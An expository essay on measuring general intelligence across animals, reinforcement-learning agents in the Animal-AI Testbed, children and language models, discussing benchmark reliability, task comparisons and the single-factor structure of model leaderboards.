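In 2020, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues pooled 555 correlations between animals' scores on different cognitive tasks. The average was 0.185, which they considered weak support for general intelligence in animals. Noisy tests may be part of the reason the average is so low, since an animal often does each task only once or twice and may be distracted. If half of the variation in each score is noise, a true correlation of 0.37 will be measured as 0.185.

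A hungry, bold mouse may do better than a timid one on every task an experimenter sets, without being any better at learning. Researchers can't tell a mouse to try its best, so they have trouble separating ability from motivation.

### A short test that a simple program passed

Testing artificial agents avoids the problems of hunger and nervousness but introduces others. In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues built a small test derived from universal intelligence, the definition that counts reward across all computable environments. A player moved between linked cells while two objects followed a repeating pattern, one leaving rewards and the other leaving penalties. Twenty people and a Q-learning program each played seven games, with three to nine cells. Q-learning is a basic method that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation.

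The people did not score significantly better than the Q-learning program. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took this as a sign that something was wrong with the test, rather than as evidence that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person.

Seven games may be too few, but their similarity is probably the more serious fault. A standard formula gives the reliability of a total score over k tasks as kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between pairs of tasks. If r is 0.2, the reliability is 0.64 for seven tasks and 0.91 for 40. A thousand games as alike as these would very reliably measure skill at finding rewards in a small set of cells, but a person's ability to read, plan or use a tool would still not affect the score.

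### 900 tasks from animal research

The most direct test of whether simple abilities go together in artificial agents is the Animal-AI Testbed, which its designers copied largely from experiments on animals. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated fenced arena 40 times as wide as the ball-shaped agent inside it. The agent sees from its own position and can go forward or backward and turn. Green and yellow balls are food. Red balls and red areas of floor end the attempt in failure, and the score drops slowly over time to represent hunger.

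The testbed has 300 tasks in ten levels, and each task has three slightly different versions, for 900 in all. In the first levels, the agent has to do little more than walk up to visible food. Later levels involve detours, lights that go out, food that rolls out of sight, and blocks that the agent must use as tools.

In 2019 the designers ran the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that gave 60 teams four months to build an agent. The teams could practice with every object in the arena, but they never saw the tasks. The designers hid the tasks to follow good practice in animal research, where researchers often count only an animal's first encounter with a new apparatus. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) compares the entries with a hand-written program that steered by how much food-colored and danger-colored light it saw on its left and right. The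 averages in the table cover only the entries that did better than this program overall.

| Kind of task | Hand-written program (% passed) | Average competitor | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-maze, usually with both arms in view | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Choosing the larger number of food items | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Continuing when the lights go out | 28.9 | 40.5 | 57.8 |
| Maze with several arms around a center | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
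| Going around a barrier to reach food | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Working out where hidden food must be | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
| Object permanence | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Using an object as a tool | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |

The organizers learned very little from the Y-mazes, since a program that only compared colors passed almost as many of them as the average competitor did. The program did as well as the competitors at "counting", probably because more food makes a larger patch of color.

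T-mazes, in which the agent cannot see both arms at once, were also easy. The Animal-AI Olympics results page marks them as solved, because three agents passed all nine. The ten best teams averaged 66% on T-mazes but only 9% on object permanence and 2% on tool use. So among these agents, success in T-mazes did not mean success on the harder tasks.

Crosby and colleagues also checked whether the good agents did well on every kind of task. They compared each agent's average score across the kinds of task, excluding the introductory ones, with how much its scores varied from one kind to another. Only the two best agents in the competition, Trrrrr and ironbar, fell on the "general" side of the line they drew. This weakly supports the idea of a general ability, because even these two failed most of the hard tasks.

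### Food that goes out of sight

Even chicks a few days old show some object permanence, so the agents' 8% looks very poor for such an early ability.

In one of the simpler tasks, the program holds the agent still while a green ball drops behind a wall, then releases the agent. The agent has to walk around the wall to a ball it can no longer see. It could pass by heading for the last place where it saw something green, which takes about as much memory as the one-lamp corridor. That strategy fails in harder tasks. In one, the ball starts in the middle of a deadly red area, and the lights go out while it rolls behind a wall on the left. When the lights come back on, an agent that heads for the last place it saw the ball will enter the red area.

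As a control, experiments with chicks use two screens, one of them too small to hide the object. An agent that has learned to look behind any wall would search behind both, so a chick that searches only behind the large screen must know something about the object's size.

An agent's behavior during a failed task was sometimes more informative than the failure. Trrrrr's developer had given it a small reward in training for moving upward, so that it would learn to use ramps. In a task where food had dropped into a hole, it circled on a large ramp and never searched for the food. Failing one object permanence task may therefore reflect only a learned tendency to stay on ramps. Researchers have since produced more than 12,000 object permanence tasks for the arena, which should make it easier to distinguish failures like this from a missing ability.

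### The same tasks for children

The designers had assumed that people would find the tasks easy. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) turned 40 of the tasks, four from each level, into an online game. They compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 competition agents, after removing any child or agent that could not reliably walk up to food. The children watched a two-minute video, practiced the controls and got twice as much time as the agents.

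On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents earned 34%, but the gap depended heavily on the level. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen agent outscored a randomly chosen child. Ties count as half, so 50% would mean the groups did equally well.

| Level | What it tests | Chance that the agent did better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaching food in an open arena | 35% |
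| 2 | Choosing the better food | 43% |
| 3 | Getting around and over obstacles | 3% |
| 4 | Avoiding danger | 17% |
| 5 | Spatial reasoning, and food on supports | 13% |
| 6 | Earlier tasks in new colors and shapes | 10% |
| 7 | Earlier tasks with the lights going out | 19% |
| 8 | Object permanence and working memory | 5% |
| 9 | Comparing numbers of food items | 14% |
| 10 | Using objects as tools | 25% |

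The difference between the agents and the children was statistically significant on every level except 1 and 2. Someone who tested only those two levels would have concluded that the agents were about as capable as a child. On levels 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10, none of the 30 agents averaged a pass across the four tasks, while at least some children did on each level. The gap was smaller on level 10 mainly because the children also did badly.

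The order of difficulty also differed. The children's scores fell quite steadily from level 1 to level 10, but the agents' average scores showed no significant trend. A milestone test relies on its designer's sense of what is easy, which in this case predicted the children's results but not the agents'. For example, the agents did much worse at walking up to visible food when the walls and floor were an unfamiliar color, a change that hardly affects a child.

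Trrrrr earned 48.8% of the available points on the 40 tasks and ironbar earned 49.0%. Both did better than about 22% of the children overall. But ironbar did better than 97% of the children on level 1 and only 1% on level 6, while Trrrrr did better than 46% and 18%. Trrrrr had passed every T-maze in the competition, yet it ranked at the very bottom of the children's range on the four object permanence tasks. These comparisons use only four tasks per level, so the exact percentiles mean little, but the total score is still a poor description of either agent because it leaves out these differences.

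Two tasks required an agent to wait for better food before taking the food that would end the attempt. One agent passed only the first task, and the other passed only the second. Voudouris and colleagues suspect that neither agent had a general ability to wait, and that each succeeded because of that particular arena's layout.

The children's results also have problems. The children did badly at using a hook to pull food toward themselves, which human infants can do with real objects before their first birthday. Their scores fell into two loose groups, and the best predictor of a child's group was how often they played video games with a joystick. Age made no significant difference. A general factor extracted from these scores might partly measure skill at video games.

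Later agents did not catch up. *The Animal-AI Environment* reports results for agents trained with two well-known learning methods, PPO and Dreamer-v3, for 25 million steps each. Unlike the competitors, these agents practiced on one version of every task in the testbed. Even so, Dreamer-v3 would have placed only 25th out of 64, and PPO would have placed 61st, one place behind an agent that moved at random.

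Trrrrr and ironbar also used PPO, but their developers customized it and designed their own practice arenas, and ironbar trained for only 20 million steps. The same basic method therefore came first, second and 61st. Each score in the arena measures one trained agent, so it is not safe to credit the score to the learning method.

### Language models in the same arena

Language models know far more than these agents. In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the children's 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On each turn, the model received a picture of what was in front of it and a record of any earlier moves. It replied with short commands, such as "Go" with a distance or "Turn" with an angle, and could also write down its reasoning. It had up to 30 turns per attempt. Each model tried each task three times,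 for a total of 12 attempts per level.

The models passed some tasks on levels 1 and 2, occasionally succeeded on levels 5, 6 and 8, and otherwise scored close to zero. The children did better on every level. In this first experiment, no model did better than the competition's top ten agents on any level, although those agents were small networks that could not have read the instructions.

In a second experiment, Mecattaf and colleagues showed the models a worked example before the first three levels. The example made no consistent difference. GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3, reaching the lower part of the children's range, while Gemini got slightly worse on both.

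These scores probably understate what the models understood. A model that rotated halfway around got one picture at the end and could miss food that it had swept past. Models often lined up almost correctly, went just past the food and had to come back. Their instructions were never to rotate by less than 25 degrees, so a small correction took two of their 30 turns. The children could adjust their course continuously, and they got better at the controls over the 40 tasks, whereas the models started afresh each time. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that steering may have been harder than the reasoning on some tasks.

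Nobody seems to have published results for the leading models of 2026 on these 40 tasks, but there are hints that they would do better. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli (2026) let that model steer a real mobile robot, which it had not been trained to do. It kept track of objects that had left the camera's view, and after bumping into something it backed up to look at the result. The study was exploratory and lacked the controls needed to rule out simpler explanations. Remembering that a chair is off to the left is also easier than working out where a ball has rolled in the dark.

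Developers can also teach object permanence directly. *Cosmos-Reason1* (2025) describes models that learned it through training on space, time and simple physics, and reports that existing models struggled with it. Such training is useful for building robots, but it makes passing an object permanence test a weaker sign of general ability.

The broadest recent comparison covers judgment rather than action. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 language models 258 experiments on human common sense, on topics such as blame, other people's beliefs and how objects move. They used R² to measure how closely each model's average answers followed people's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

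| Form of the experiment | Best model | One half of the human participants compared with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Among models with published weights, larger ones matched people better, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.81 between size and fit. Common sense therefore seems to improve with size, but Wu and colleagues found that it improved much more slowly than scores in mathematics and coding. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people least well on physical reasoning.

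Many of the questions, such as how much blame someone deserves, have no correct answer, so a model that matches people poorly is not always making a mistake. On the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%, and the difference was not significant. None of the experiments involved acting over several steps, so they don't test whether a model would find the ball behind the wall.

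### One score for a language model

Researchers have much more data on exams and coding, because developers run the same benchmarks on every new model. In 2023 David Ilić analyzed public leaderboards, one of which covered 1,232 language models, and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in their scores. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found about 80% in 2024, using a different set of models and tests. In people, a single factor typically accounts for only 40% to 50% of the variation.

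In 2023, however, Ryan Burnell and colleagues examined 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors fitted the results better than a single factor: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modeling.

The research group Epoch AI uses the idea of a single factor to put models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which pools dozens of benchmarks. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this curve:

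expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. For an invented benchmark with D = 140 and a = 0.1, a model with C = 150 should score 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, and one with C = 130 should score 27%.

Nobody knows C, D or a in advance, so a program estimates them together. It starts with guesses, predicts every recorded score, and adjusts the guesses to shrink the errors. Shifting or stretching the whole scale would leave the predictions the same, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The method can compare an old model with a new one even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. This is useful because developers stop using old benchmarks when they become too easy.

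But the method gives every model a single capability score, whether or not one score describes it well. Epoch also looked for patterns that this general score left out. In the clearest one, some models were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, while others had the opposite profile. Anthropic's models fit the first profile so strongly that Epoch jokingly named the pattern "Claudiness".

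The choice of models is also a large reason the percentages are so high. If a psychologist gave the same tests to 4-year-olds and 18-year-olds, almost everything would correlate, even vocabulary with shoe size, because both rise with age. A leaderboard that mixes tiny models with huge ones has the same problem, with the amount of training in place of age.

Suppose two benchmarks each correlate 0.9 with the computing power used in training, and 0.85 with each other. Training alone would produce a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 between them. The correlation that remains among models with equal training is:

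(0.85 − 0.81) ÷ (1 − 0.81) = 0.21

Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, the main factor rose steadily with training compute. Ilić found a moderate correlation of 0.49 between the factor and model size, so size explains only part of it. But models also learn from much the same internet text, and many on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals, so counting them separately overstates the number of independent cases. Developers also tend to improve mathematics, coding and science together, because customers want all three.

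The factor is still useful for prediction. A new language model's scores on other exams can help predict how it will do on an unfamiliar one, whatever causes the scores to correlate. The prediction is less reliable the less the new model resembles earlier ones, and it may fail for an agent produced in a different way.

### Mazes and exams in the same table

We lack the evidence to decide whether simple embodied tasks belong to the same factor as exams and coding. The competition agents never took exams, and the leaderboards contain few tasks that require a model to move around. Mecattaf and colleagues tested only three language models in the arena. With three models, even a correlation of 0.99 between arena and exam scores would not be statistically significant.

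The answer could also depend on which agents a researcher includes. The next table shows invented scores for three language models and three agents trained only to navigate.

| Agent | Exam score | Maze score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model 1 | 50 | 10 |
| Language model 2 | 70 | 20 |
| Language model 3 | 90 | 30 |
| Navigation agent 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Navigation agent 2 | 0 | 90 |
| Navigation agent 3 | 0 | 100 |

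Among the language models, maze and exam scores correlate perfectly. Across all six agents, the correlation is −0.87, so a high maze score suggests that the agent will fail the exam. The point-goal agent of 2019 and GPT-4o, which scored poorly on SPACE, are real examples of this mismatch.

The question rarely comes up for people, because they grow up with bodies and normally learn both to walk and to talk. Artificial agents can have either skill without the other, so even if simple abilities and general ability were correlated among language models, we couldn't assume the same of an evolved agent that was never trained on text.

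A proper test would need several dozen models that differ in design and training as well as size. Each would take the exams and coding tests and also play the arena tasks, with controls fine enough that steering was not the main obstacle. The researcher would then compare models with similar amounts of training to see whether those that find hidden food also do well on exams. The test could usefully include some agents that have never learned from text. They would score zero on any written exam, so the researcher would have to measure their general ability with broad tasks that need no language. The Animal-AI levels are among the few that exist.
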